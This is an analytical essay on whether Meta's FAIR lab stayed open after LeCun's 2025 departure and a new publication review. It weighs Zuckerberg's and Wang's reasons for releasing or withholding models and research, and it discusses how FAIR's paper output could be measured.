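LeCun thinks a system that tried to predict every detail of a video would fail because most of the details are unpredictable. His design, JEPA, learns an abstract description of a scene that omits unpredictable details, and makes its predictions within that description. If someone pushes a glass off a table, such a system should predict that the glass will fall and probably break, but not where each splinter will land. LeCun wants to apply the method to jet engines, steelworks and chemical plants, whose thousands of sensors no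 existing technique can combine into one complete model. He told Heikkilä that Meta's lack of interest in these uses was another reason to leave.

These are disagreements about science, not openness. A company could publish its research or keep it secret whether it backed language models or world models. NYU (2026) likewise summarizes his *New York Times* interview of that January as a warning that the industry's emphasis on language models could stall progress.

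Outside commentators mostly took LeCun's side on the same grounds. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, argued that his exit showed how far Zuckerberg had moved from seeking the next big shift in AI to copying ChatGPT. The scientist Gary Marcus was a more surprising ally, because he has criticized LeCun for years. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he wrote that neither Zuckerberg nor Wang knows more about AI than LeCun does, and that research is what LeCun does best. Olson objected to a lack of ambition, and Marcus to executives overruling a scientist. Both objections support letting researchers choose their topics, but neither bears directly on whether FAIR could publish.

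According to French Tech Journal, LeCun said at VivaTech that Zuckerberg had created TBD Lab to bridge FAIR and the Llama organization, and that FAIR then got pulled into its short-term objectives. He said there was also talk of restricting publications, and by then he had had enough. This is the best on-the-record support for the view that FAIR's openness ended, since LeCun gives both a loss of independence and a threat to publication as reasons for leaving. But the account is a reporter's paraphrase from seven months after he announced his exit, and "talk of" a restriction could mean anything from a rumor to a rule.

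LeCun had been more cautious in January. He told MIT Technology Review that American companies were making a strategic mistake by becoming less transparent as competition grew. He said that OpenAI had gone from very open to very closed and that Anthropic had always been closed, but he said only that we would see about Meta. In April, Meta launched its Muse Spark model with closed weights. When Steven Levy suggested in a June interview that people no longer looked to Meta to carry the torch for open AI, LeCun joked that it was "carrying the PyTorch".

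LeCun's departure is weak evidence that Meta had restricted publishing, because he would probably have left even if Meta had dropped the extra review in September 2025, perhaps a few months later. He would still have disagreed with his colleagues about language models and had little prospect of working on jet engines at Meta, and investors would still have wanted to fund him. His departure is better evidence for the claim about protectors, because FAIR lost its most famous advocate of open research whatever his reasons were.

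### AMI Labs

LeCun named his company Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI, after the research program he had run at FAIR. Fortune (2025) reported a fundraising target of €500 million, about $586 million. By 10 March 2026 the company had raised $1.03 billion and was valued at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. LeCun chose Paris for the headquarters and took no venture capital from Silicon Valley, according to *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, French Tech Journal's summary of a podcast interview.

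LeCun did not want to run the company. He told MIT Technology Review that he had more or less hated being FAIR's director. He is AMI's executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, a former colleague at Meta AI, is chief executive. The founders listed by AMI Labs also include Mike Rabbat and Pascale Fung, who were senior researchers at FAIR before they joined and are the clearest cases of FAIR scientists who followed LeCun. Saining Xie had also worked at FAIR, but he had moved to a university job well before 2025. Laurent Solly was a Meta executive in Europe, not a scientist. It is not established how many less senior researchers went with them.

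AMI promises on its website to work with academic researchers "via open publications and open source". According to VKTR, the company's policy is to publish its findings and release substantial portions of its code. VKTR warns that the promise will be tested, with OpenAI as the obvious comparison. "Substantial portions" leaves AMI room to hold things back, much as "where possible" did in Facebook's description of FAIR.

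The Wikipedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says that nobody expects a saleable product from AMI for around five years, so the company also has little to hide from competitors for now, just as FAIR had little to hide in 2013. AMI's policy shows what LeCun still believes about research, but it cannot yet show that a company will keep such a promise when doing so costs money.

The partnership with Meta is harder to trace. In November 2025 LeCun wrote that Meta would be a partner, and a person familiar with Meta's plans told Bloomberg that the two sides were still finalizing the details. In January, when MIT Technology Review asked whether Meta might become a customer, LeCun said it could be the first but that this remained to be seen, which suggests the two sides had not yet signed a contract. Bloomberg did not name Meta among the investors in March, but its list may have been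 incomplete, and a partner does not have to invest.

AMI's first official partner was Nabla, a French company led by LeBrun that makes software for doctors. AMI later announced a partnership with G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, according to French Tech Journal. There is no clear sign that the Meta partnership took effect. It may have been slow to start, or the announcement may have been a parting courtesy.

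### From one departure to the end of a culture

LeCun founded FAIR, but his departure need not by itself end the lab's culture of openness. He had already given up the directorship in 2018, and FAIR kept publishing papers and code for years under other people. Its researchers also left in large numbers while it was still plainly open. Goldman notes that two researchers on the first Llama paper later founded Mistral, a French AI company, and that another, a FAIR research director, went to Apple.

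LeCun's praise of FAIR fits this more hopeful reading only loosely, because he was praising twelve years of past work and could have been proud of it while thinking the laboratory's best days were behind it. In January he said that FAIR had been extremely successful at research but that Meta had been less successful at turning that research into products. This remark is more useful because he made it after leaving, when he had less need for tact. He added that people make decisions rationally and that there was no reason to be upset, so he doesn't seem to think Meta set out to destroy the laboratory. The planned partnership would have been stronger evidence of continuity, since FAIR and AMI might have kept working together, but it didn't happen.

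The better argument that openness has ended is that LeCun was one of several senior people who left within about eight months. Pineau, the public face of Meta's open approach, left in May 2025. The October layoffs included some senior FAIR directors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025), though the article does not name them or say how many. LeCun, Rabbat and Fung left after that. Senior scientists do much to maintain a laboratory's customs. They decide which projects deserve a chance, teach new researchers what finished work looks like, and can argue with an executive who wants to hold a paper back. A laboratory can replace one such person fairly easily, but replacing five or six at once is much harder, particularly when the company is also changing the laboratory's purpose.

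LeCun's widely repeated prediction that many people who had not yet left would leave does not belong in this count. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes it and refers to a wave of departures from Meta's AI division, but in the interview itself LeCun was talking about GenAI, the product group that Zuckerberg sidelined after Llama 4, not FAIR.

Rob Fergus is the main reason to doubt the claim that FAIR had no protector left. Digital Watch reported that he reaffirmed Meta's long-term commitment to AI when he returned in 2025 to run the laboratory he had helped found. Bosworth, who had argued for releasing Llama 2, also stayed when LeCun left. But LeCun had negotiated directly with Zuckerberg before the laboratory existed, whereas Fergus reported to Wang, who also ran the team that wanted FAIR's ideas. Fergus might believe in open research as firmly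 as LeCun and still have much less power to insist on it.

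## The views that openness survived and that it had to narrow

Zuckerberg says Meta still believes in openness. Since Meta's assurances about FAIR in 2022 and the spring of 2025, he has mostly talked about models and who gets to use the most capable ones. But he and Wang have also given reasons for Meta to share less than it used to, so some of the same people support both the view that openness survived and the view that it had to narrow.

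### Wide access to strong AI

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for wide access in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. He expects people to be using AI that exceeds human capacity within a few years. If only a few institutions control it, he argues, everyone else will depend on their goodwill, which history gives little reason to rely on. He would rather give everyone a personal agent that works toward that person's goals, so that people, companies and governments keep one another in check.

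He illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, he thinks justice would be fairer than it is now because money and skill would matter less. He reasons the same way about hacking. One person with superhuman skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, system owners could use it to find and fix weaknesses. He adds that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws.

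Zuckerberg therefore thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He repeated the point on a podcast in September, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. On this view, who runs FAIR matters much less than whether ordinary people get to use strong AI.

The argument is weakest for biology. In a lawsuit, each side's lawyer can answer the other's, but someone who releases a dangerous virus does not have to defeat anybody else's AI. The defenders need vaccines, factories and time, and having the same model gives them none of these directly. Zuckerberg concedes that there are few precedents. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and he wants governments to control the physical materials and approve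 new treatments faster. He writes that the strategy should change if harmful cases start to appear. That policy is reasonable for a model that Meta runs on its own computers and can alter or switch off, but it is much less reassuring for open weights, because Meta cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

Other critics reject the choice between concentrating superintelligence and distributing it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment". He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development and favors tools that people can control.

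Wide access is also different from openness. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, but they would use them through Meta's products. Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* reports that in the September interview he doubted that billions of people would ever buy a powerful desktop computer and set up an agent on it at home. The following month, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertised a model for that kind of computer, so Meta offers both hosted access and a model people can run themselves. But someone who uses Meta's free agent learns nothing about how Meta built it, and Meta could keep nearly every promise in the essay without publishing another scientific paper.

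Zuckerberg does not mention FAIR or research papers in the essay. The closest he comes is listing "open inquiry" among the values that brought humanity this far and praising the open-source biology models from Biohub, a research organization he started with his wife. Anyone who cites the essay as evidence that FAIR's openness survived has to assume that a company in favor of wide access will also let its scientists publish, which is possible but not promised in the essay.

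### Helping competitors

On Meta's earnings call of 30 July 2025, an analyst asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking on open source had changed, and he replied that it hadn't particularly (Meta, 2025). He said Meta had always released some models and kept others, and he expected it to go on producing leading open ones. But he added that some models were getting so big that few others could use them in practice, and he wondered whether sharing those was "primarily helping competitors".

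A student or a small company can run a small model on a machine they already own. The largest models need far more hardware, and the organizations that have it are disproportionately Meta's rivals. As models grow, a larger share of the benefit from a release goes to competitors rather than the public.

Zuckerberg's argument about models applies at least as well to training methods. Suppose a team tries ten ways of making a large training run cheaper and only one works. If the team publishes that method in detail, a competitor can skip the nine failures and, with enough processors, use the method in its next model. This would explain why Meta reportedly pressed FAIR to share less of its research.

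In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg writes that innovations in AI are copied within months, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people want the most advanced model. In 2020 LeCun had concluded the opposite, that such short leads were hardly worth protecting. Each could have been right at the time. Facebook did not yet have a chatbot that people might leave for a better one, so it lost little then when Google caught up. By 2026 Meta was competing directly for those users.

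Secrecy has limits too, because researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, and Meta itself had hired heavily from its competitors. A company that stops publishing also loses some of the criticism and outside improvements that made FAIR's work better. The argument for secrecy is strong only for research close to a product. It gives Meta a good reason to withhold a method that TBD Lab is about to use, but hardly any reason to withhold a study of how robots learn to grasp objects.

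In the essay, Zuckerberg uses the speed of copying to argue for faster construction of data centers, for export controls on chips and against rules that would delay American releases. He does not use it to argue for secrecy. He even defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, on the principle that anyone may learn from what they can observe. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). A company can sincerely hold Zuckerberg's principle and still be careful about what it lets others observe.

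### Helping people do harm

On the morning of that earnings call, Zuckerberg published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not say what the concerns were. The usual worry is that a capable model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for such requests and block the accounts that make them. Someone who has the weights can run the model unobserved, and can often retrain it to stop refusing those requests.

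In 2026, Wang told Bloomberg that Muse Spark, which Meta launched that April, had "triggered some high risk areas" early in its training, particularly in biology. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* reports that Meta kept the weights closed because it could not safely contain these risks in an open release, and that Wang thinks other laboratories face the same problem. Telecomlive presents this as an admission that Meta's open-source approach had reached its limits. That goes further than its quotes from Wang, which are about one model's test results.

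Meta did not present the closed launch as the end of open models, either. That day Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The Singju Post's *Alexandr Wang’s Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)* (2026) summarizes Wang as stressing responsible, open-source technology in a speech in India two months earlier. If anything ended, it was the expectation that Meta would routinely release its main model's weights.

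A warning early in training is a good reason to keep testing, but it does not show whether the finished model will be too dangerous to release, because developers do much of their safety training later. When Meta released the weights of a version of Muse Spark in October, it said that the model had received extra safety training and met its internal risk thresholds (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). If Meta's account is right, the biological risk justified a delay of about six months and some additional work, but not keeping the Muse models closed for good.

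Some researchers outside Meta would also base how much a developer shares on the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on careful risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than "ideology or commercial pressure". The report found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. A developer that says it is being careful is therefore usually applying a threshold it chose itself.

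The danger of misuse is a serious reason to hold back some weights, and it could also justify holding back an occasional paper, such as one with detailed instructions for removing a model's safeguards. But most of the work FAIR was known for, in areas such as computer vision and speech, would be of little use to someone planning an attack. If Meta tightened its review of all FAIR's papers, the fear of helping competitors explains this much better than the fear of bioweapons.

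### What Zuckerberg promised in 2025 and 2026

Meta's promises about openness changed less than they seemed to. Journalists read the 2025 letter as a retreat. Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, called it a signal that Meta was changing how it planned to release AI models. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, contrasted it with Zuckerberg's 2024 claim that open source was "necessary". But Zuckerberg had also said before the letter that Meta might hold back a model with unsafe capabilities. The 2026 essay then looked like a return to openness.

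| Subject | Letter of 30 July 2025 | Essay of 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Meta will be careful about what it releases | Meta will resume releasing "some" open-source models "soon" |
| Who decides | Nothing | The board approves the safety criteria for releases and reviews whether each release meets them |
| Access to AI | An aim to share the benefits as broadly as possible | Free versions for billions of people, and a mode so private that Meta cannot see the content |
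| Research papers and training methods | Nothing | Nothing |

The letter commits Meta to almost nothing that anyone could check. Zuckerberg named no model, test or date, and Meta could have satisfied the sentence about care by releasing everything after a review or by releasing nothing. The essay makes a firmer commitment, since "resume" implies that releases had stopped and readers can hold Meta to "soon." Meta kept that promise by releasing a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, the same day and Muse Spark Open about two months later. But "some" lets Meta keep any particular model closed, and Zuckerberg told the Sources podcast in September that Meta did not open-source everything.

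The most substantial addition is the board's new role, which means Zuckerberg will not be the only person who decides whether a model is safe to release. He acknowledges, however, that Meta is founder-controlled, which limits how far its directors can go against him. He gave the board power over safety criteria but not over openness, so Meta could still keep a model's weights closed for commercial reasons even if the directors agreed it was safe. He did not promise to publish the criteria.

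Zuckerberg's emphasis changed more than his commitments. In the letter, he mentioned open release mainly as a risk, while in the essay he treated withholding powerful models as the greater danger. Both positions are compatible with releasing some models and withholding others, which he had told investors Meta always did.

### Openness as a business strategy

A more sceptical reading is that Meta was open when openness helped its business, so a new strategy was bound to change what it shared. Meta could afford to give Llama away because its revenue comes from advertising. Around the release of Llama 3.1, Joe Spisak, who led product management for generative AI at Meta, told startup founders that their data and their interaction with users were their "moat", meaning an advantage competitors can't easily copy (Sequoia Capital, *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*). Few companies have more of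 either than Meta, which did not release them with Llama.

The timing of Meta's changes fits this reading fairly well. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the 2025 letter a "critical pivot" from open Llama to a product built on what only Meta knows about its users. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives commercial reasons for both later changes, saying that Meta seemed to close its models to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, then opened some again when the cost of running AI had surged and business customers wanted control of their models. Between those changes, according to *Life After Llama*, developers who had built on Llama worried about what would come next.

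Meta can also use cheap or free AI to put pressure on competitors. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that the company can fund its models from advertising revenue, while some competitors depend on subscriptions and access fees. When Meta gives away something they need to sell, it hurts them more than it hurts Meta. In the September interview, Zuckerberg said he expected Meta's agent to pay for itself through a small cut of transactions, and heavier users can buy a subscription. PPC Land found 16 uses of "open source" in his 6,542-word essay and no mention of advertising. The essay therefore leaves out the business that makes so much free access affordable, though this proves little about his motives.

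A defender of Meta could accept nearly all of this. LeCun never claimed that FAIR's openness was charity. Outsiders got PyTorch and the Segment Anything model whatever Facebook's motives were. While it lasts, a company's self-interest can be a more dependable reason to share than an executive's goodwill.

The defender could also complain that the sceptics can explain anything. They can say that Meta closed Muse Spark for business reasons and then opened a version of it for business reasons, and Wang's account of the biological tests covers the same events. The complaint is fair unless the sceptics predict where openness will fail, which they can do by looking at which business reasons for it have weakened. Once Meta was recruiting mainly with pay and computing power, it had less need of papers to attract scientists, but open weights had become useful again for winning customers and putting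 pressure on rivals. If the sceptics are right, Meta should release more weights while publishing less about how it trains models, and research far from its products should be least affected. This is their most useful prediction because it separates releasing weights from publishing research, which Zuckerberg tends to treat as the same thing.

### Four disputed points of fact

People who disagree about Meta's motives can still test their views against how much FAIR publishes, which is the most direct evidence. If its academic culture ended in 2025, its output should fall once the papers already under way have come out, and its researchers should publish less work on topics they chose themselves. If openness survived, there should be no lasting fall. Those who think it had to narrow would expect a decline mainly in papers on training large language models.

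They also disagree about how valuable released weights are. Zuckerberg counts Muse Glimmer as open source, and its users can download and alter it. But they do not get everything used to make it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. Someone who mainly wants people to have access to strong AI will think this a minor shortcoming, but it will matter more to a scientist who wants to know why the model behaves as it does.

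Safety research is a good test of the reasons Meta gave for caution. Apart from the occasional dangerous detail, fear of misuse is no reason to withhold general knowledge about making AI systems safe. If anything, it is a reason to fund more safety research, so a company worried about bioweapons should have kept doing and publishing this work. If Meta cut it along with everything else, competition and cost are likelier explanations than fear of misuse.

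A final question is how much Meta discloses about the risks of its own models. Wang's claim about biology is the best evidence that Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 for safety reasons, but outsiders can judge it only if Meta published what it tested, what the model could do and which result exceeded the limit for release. The same information would show what changed before the October release and whether the board is reviewing releases against a real standard.

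## Whether FAIR published less after the new review and the cuts

FAIR kept publishing after autumn 2025, but it is hard to say whether it published less. No reliable public count of its papers covers 2024, 2025 and 2026. Research also takes a long time to appear, so if FAIR started fewer projects in October 2025, its output might fall only slightly until well into 2026.

### What is known about the review

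Meta seems to have introduced the extra review around September 2025, a few weeks before the layoffs. The Information reported in October that Meta had made the change "in recent weeks". It called the review "additional", which suggests that FAIR's papers already went through some check.

Only two of The Information's unnamed sources described the rule. The Decoder attributed it to six people, which makes it sound better supported than it was. Still, Meta did not deny that the review existed in the reply quoted in heise's *FAIR*. A spokesperson called research one of the main pillars of Meta Superintelligence Labs and said the company had not prevented researchers from publishing.

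The staff who considered the review a restriction and the spokesperson could both be right. A researcher might submit a paper in October and get permission to publish it in April, on condition that she removes the section on training data. Meta would not have prevented her from publishing, but other scientists would get the paper six months later and could do less with it. Researchers may also pick safer topics if they expect a long argument over a paper during review.

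In its summary, heise wrote that Meta wanted to stop making FAIR's work freely available, but it then described only the push toward products that The Information had reported. FAIR's releases over the following months don't fit the summary's claim.

Meta has not disclosed who carries out the review, what they look for, how long they take or how many papers they have turned down. It also has not said whether the rule covers code and data as well as papers, whether TBD Lab's papers go through the same process, or whether the rule was still in force at the end of 2026. LeCun recalled in June 2026 that there had been talk of restricting publications, but he gave none of these details.

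It would help most to know who the reviewers are. A lawyer checking for users' private data would delay only a few papers, and few scientists would call that an attack on their freedom. A manager from TBD Lab would have a reason to hold back the papers that competitors could use. The staff's complaints and The Information's remark that sharing research can help competitors suggest a review closer to the second kind, but the reporting doesn't establish this.

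### Rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind tightened its review of publications before Meta did. In the spring of 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had brought in stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Another summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), reports that the rules included a six-month wait for certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication.

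That is more detail than anyone has reported about Meta. A six-month wait is a fairly mild restriction on basic science but a harsh one on language model research, because a training technique can be out of date before anyone else reads about it. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation. But DeepMind kept publishing. Its *Publications* page lists 268 papers, which the company calls a selection of its recent research, and the newest is dated 27 October 2026.

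The complaint about OpenAI was different. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which summarizes a WIRED report, says the company had become more guarded about negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over it, including the data scientist Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for threats to public safety.

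DeepMind was reportedly protecting methods that a competitor might copy, while OpenAI's critics accused it of holding back results that made AI look bad. Holding back bad results is probably worse for the public, because another laboratory can rediscover a method, but only the company may have the data behind an embarrassing finding. The reports about FAIR mention products and competitors but not embarrassing results, so on present evidence Meta's review looks more like DeepMind's.

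### The counts that exist

The most useful public count of companies' AI papers ended just when it could have helped show whether FAIR was publishing less. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which collects data on AI research around the world, tracked hundreds of companies. The December 2024 version of its *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* ranked Meta tenth, with 3,032 AI papers, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, first, with 11,213. ETO's *Documentation* explains that these are ten-year totals based on authors' stated affiliations, and that a paper counts in full for every company named on it.

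ETO also published yearly figures and marked the years that were still incomplete. It last updated the data on 14 October 2025, eight days before Meta's layoffs, and archived the project in May 2026. The data could serve as a baseline for 2024, but only for Meta as a whole, because ETO did not count FAIR separately.

Paper counts depend heavily on the method used. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took affiliations from the PDFs of papers at leading conferences, going back to 2010. Its company ranking lists 98 papers for Meta and 57 for Google, whereas ETO counted nearly four times as many for Alphabet as for Meta. The two counts cover different venues and years, and the PDF study focused mainly on joint work between companies and universities, but 57 papers is still a small fraction of what Google published at such conferences.

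NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the three main general conferences on machine learning, and most of the other counts cover one of them. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists the eight most common affiliations at that conference. Google is third with 550. Meta is not on the list, so its figure is at most 439, the figure for the eighth-place university.

Paper Copilot doesn't state what it counts, but it can't be papers, because it gives China a total of 12,046 and the conference accepted only about 5,300. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) puts Google's total at over 175 papers, so Paper Copilot's figure of 550 for Google is probably the number of times an author listed Google as an affiliation, or about three Google authors per paper. A company could fall in this ranking just by writing papers in smaller teams. No American company appears in the top eight of Paper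 Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*. Google dropped out too, so Meta's absence doesn't point to anything specific to Meta.

BestHub's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026; Chinese Universities Claim Top Five* credits Meta with 14 oral papers at ICLR 2026, one fewer than Microsoft and one more than MIT. Oral papers are those the organizers choose for a talk, about 4 percent of the papers accepted that year. BestHub's regional totals add up to 549 oral papers, but Paper Copilot found only 223, so BestHub must have counted many papers more than once, probably once for each institution. If so, about one in sixteen oral papers had a Meta author.

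That is a strong showing, but it is weak evidence of how the review or the cuts affected publishing. ICLR's deadline fell in September 2025, so researchers submitted these papers before the layoffs and at about the time the review began. Without a comparable 2025 figure from BestHub, it is also unclear whether 14 was a rise or a fall.

### Growth of the field, and whose papers they are

Google's figures for ICML show that a company's share of a conference's papers can be a misleading measure of how much it publishes. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2025* (2025) announced over 140 papers, and its *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) announced over 130. The number of papers accepted at the conference nearly doubled between those years, from 3,260 to 6,352, according to the Wikipedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*. Google's share therefore fell from about 4.3 percent to about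 2 percent, although its output hardly changed.

ICLR also grew, accepting 5,357 papers in 2026, about 45 percent more than the 3,704 it accepted in 2025 (ICLR, 2026). A company with 10 percent more papers accepted in 2026 than in 2025 would still have lost about a quarter of its share of the total.

Google's two totals also allow a rough before-and-after test of DeepMind's stricter rules, and they show no large drop. But they include other Google teams, and the company gave only "over" 140 and "over" 130, not exact counts. Meta has no comparable pair of public totals.

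Even a correct count of Meta's papers would not show how many came from FAIR. Because FAIR belongs to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its scientists can truthfully put either name on a paper. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News said that one paper under the new division's name came from people who were working on it before the reorganization and happened to publish after the name changed. The commenter may be wrong about that paper, but if authors switch names, FAIR's count goes down and the division's goes up even though their work hasn't changed.

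Papers written with university partners also make the count harder to interpret. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz et al., 2025) counted each distinct affiliation on every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and noted that many leading authors now hold both a university post and a company post. FAIR had encouraged such dual posts since its early years. Under ETO's method, a paper by one FAIR scientist and nine university scientists counts as a full paper for Meta. Meta's count could therefore stay the same even if it published much less of its own research, as long as it joined more university projects.

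Departures also make FAIR's papers harder to count. A scientist laid off in October 2025 might finish a paper at another company the following March. She could list Meta, where she did the work, or her new employer, or both. In its list for NeurIPS 2025, Google puts an asterisk beside authors who did the work while at Google. Anyone counting FAIR's papers would need a similar rule, particularly for the months after the layoffs.

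### How long a fall would take to show

Suppose a hypothetical laboratory starts 30 projects a month, and each one leads to a single paper. A project takes between 6 and 18 months, with every length in that range equally likely. The laboratory has worked this way for years, so it also publishes 30 papers a month. At the start of October 2025, it cuts new projects by 30 percent, to 21 a month.

The laboratory's output does not change for six months, because every paper published before April 2026 began before the cut. By the start of December 2026, 14 months have passed, so any paper published then that took less than 14 months began after the cut. Papers that take 6 to 14 months cover 8 months of the 12-month range, so they would normally make up two thirds of the total, or 20 of the 30. Their number falls by 30 percent, to 14, while the 10 papers from older projects are unaffected. The laboratory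 therefore publishes 24 papers, 20 percent fewer than before. The full 30 percent fall does not show until April 2027.

A review acts on finished papers, so it affects output immediately. If reviewers rejected a fifth of all papers starting in October 2025, output would drop from 30 papers a month to 24. If they instead delayed a fifth of the papers by six months, output would drop to 24 but return to 30 in April 2026, when the delayed papers would begin to come out.

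| Papers a month (invented) | 30 percent fewer new projects | Review refuses a fifth of papers | Review delays a fifth by six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| December 2025 | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| July 2026 | 28 | 24 | 30 |
| December 2026 | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| April 2027 | 21 | 24 | 30 |

The laboratory with fewer projects and the laboratory with the strict review publish the same number of papers in December 2026, but their numbers differ in the earlier months. The winter of 2025–26 is therefore the most useful period for checking whether Meta's review was blocking papers, because the cuts would have had little time to reduce the number of finished projects.

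Annual totals would show little of this. With fewer new projects, the laboratory in the example would publish about 330 papers in 2026 instead of 360, a fall of 8 percent. Chance alone could easily change a year's total by 20 papers.

FAIR's case is more complicated than the example. Layoffs leave some projects with nobody to finish them, which would reduce output sooner, but people who expect to leave may rush to publish, which would raise it for a while. If AI tools have shortened research projects, the cuts would also affect output earlier than the table shows. A laboratory that loses staff does not necessarily cut its projects in proportion, since it can drop the weakest ones or put fewer people on each.

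### How to make a sound count

Most of the data needed for a better count is already public. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, has a collection of data sets on accepted ICML papers, one for each year. The 2026 data set includes each paper's authors, abstract and keywords and, where known, the number of the matching preprint, but not affiliations. Anyone doing the count would have to extract those from the papers and check a sample by hand, because automatic extraction often makes mistakes.

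Counting preprints by month, starting in January 2024, would measure openness better than counting accepted papers by conference, because acceptance depends heavily on the reviewers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions, about one in four. A rejected paper can still be available as a preprint, and it should count. A paper that appears both as a preprint and at a conference should count once, from the date it first appeared.

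Each paper would then go into one of four groups: papers led by FAIR, by another MSL team, or by a university with a FAIR co-author, and papers that list the affiliation only as "Meta". For the last group, the authors' earlier papers and personal pages would often show which team they belonged to. It would be sensible to publish a fractional count next to the ordinary one, where a paper with one FAIR author out of ten adds a tenth of a paper to FAIR's total, so that joining many university projects no longer makes up for publishing less in-house work.

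The count should also follow a fixed group of people, such as everyone who published under FAIR's name in the year before September 2025. This would show how many of them still publish and where they work, and it would include papers missing from FAIR's count only because they list a different affiliation. Applying the same method to Google and Microsoft would help account for growth across the field. Dividing by the number of researchers would show whether FAIR's remaining scientists publish less or there are just fewer of them, but FAIR's current size isn't public.

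Outsiders cannot count papers that Meta never released. Meta could fill this gap without revealing any research results by publishing how many papers its reviewers received, how many they approved, changed or refused, and how long the reviews took.

### Whether the kind of work changed

Meta's research teams continued to release work after October 2025, so the company did not shut down their publishing altogether. Blockchain.News' *Meta AI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) lists what Meta had at its booth that December. Meta demonstrated DINOv3, which learns to analyze images without human labels, and UMA, which predicts the behavior of molecules and materials. Researchers also gave short talks on SAM 3, the latest Segment Anything model, and Omnilingual ASR, a speech-recognition system for a very large number of languages.

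In March 2026, Meta and the World Resources Institute announced an open-source model that maps the height of the world's forests, along with the maps it had produced. According to There's An AI For That, a website that automatically lists AI papers, the accompanying paper had a co-author from the University of Maryland, and its title says that the new version uses DINOv3.

Meta also kept releasing code. At the end of April 2026, facebookresearch, its research account on GitHub, had 1,376 public repositories, up from 1,312 in an earlier, undated copy of the page. FAIR's chemistry team had updated its library on the day of the later count. The number of repositories is a crude measure, because the account includes abandoned projects and software from other parts of Meta, and a small utility counts for as much as the Segment Anything model.

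A commercially minded reviewer would have had little reason to stop most of these projects. A map of tree heights, for example, would not help a competitor draw users away from Meta's assistant. Some of the projects, including DINOv3 and UMA, also came out before the review began. Together, the projects are reasonable evidence that FAIR could still publish research far from Meta's main products, which both Zuckerberg's defenders and the sceptics would expect.

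Papers on training large models are a harder test of openness, because the commercial case for keeping that work secret is strongest. The website There's An AI For That lists a paper from 2 February 2026 on how noisy data can make a language model's training diverge, meaning that its errors grow instead of shrinking. Another, from two days later, was joint work with Cornell University on teaching models to reason by training only 13 parameters. In March, researchers from Meta, Nvidia, Together AI, Princeton and other institutions published FlashAttention-4, a method that competitors with the right recent chips could use immediately to speed up one of the central calculations in a language model.

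So Meta had not banned its researchers from publishing on the training of language models. The list can't show whether they published fewer such papers than before, because it doesn't separate FAIR from the rest of Meta and its details are unreliable. For example, it gives one author for a survey-like paper on reasoning that it credits to four organizations. Many of the papers also had university co-authors, who need publications for their careers and would object to a long delay. Meta may find it easier to hold back work that its own staff did alone, which is the hardest work to track with this list.

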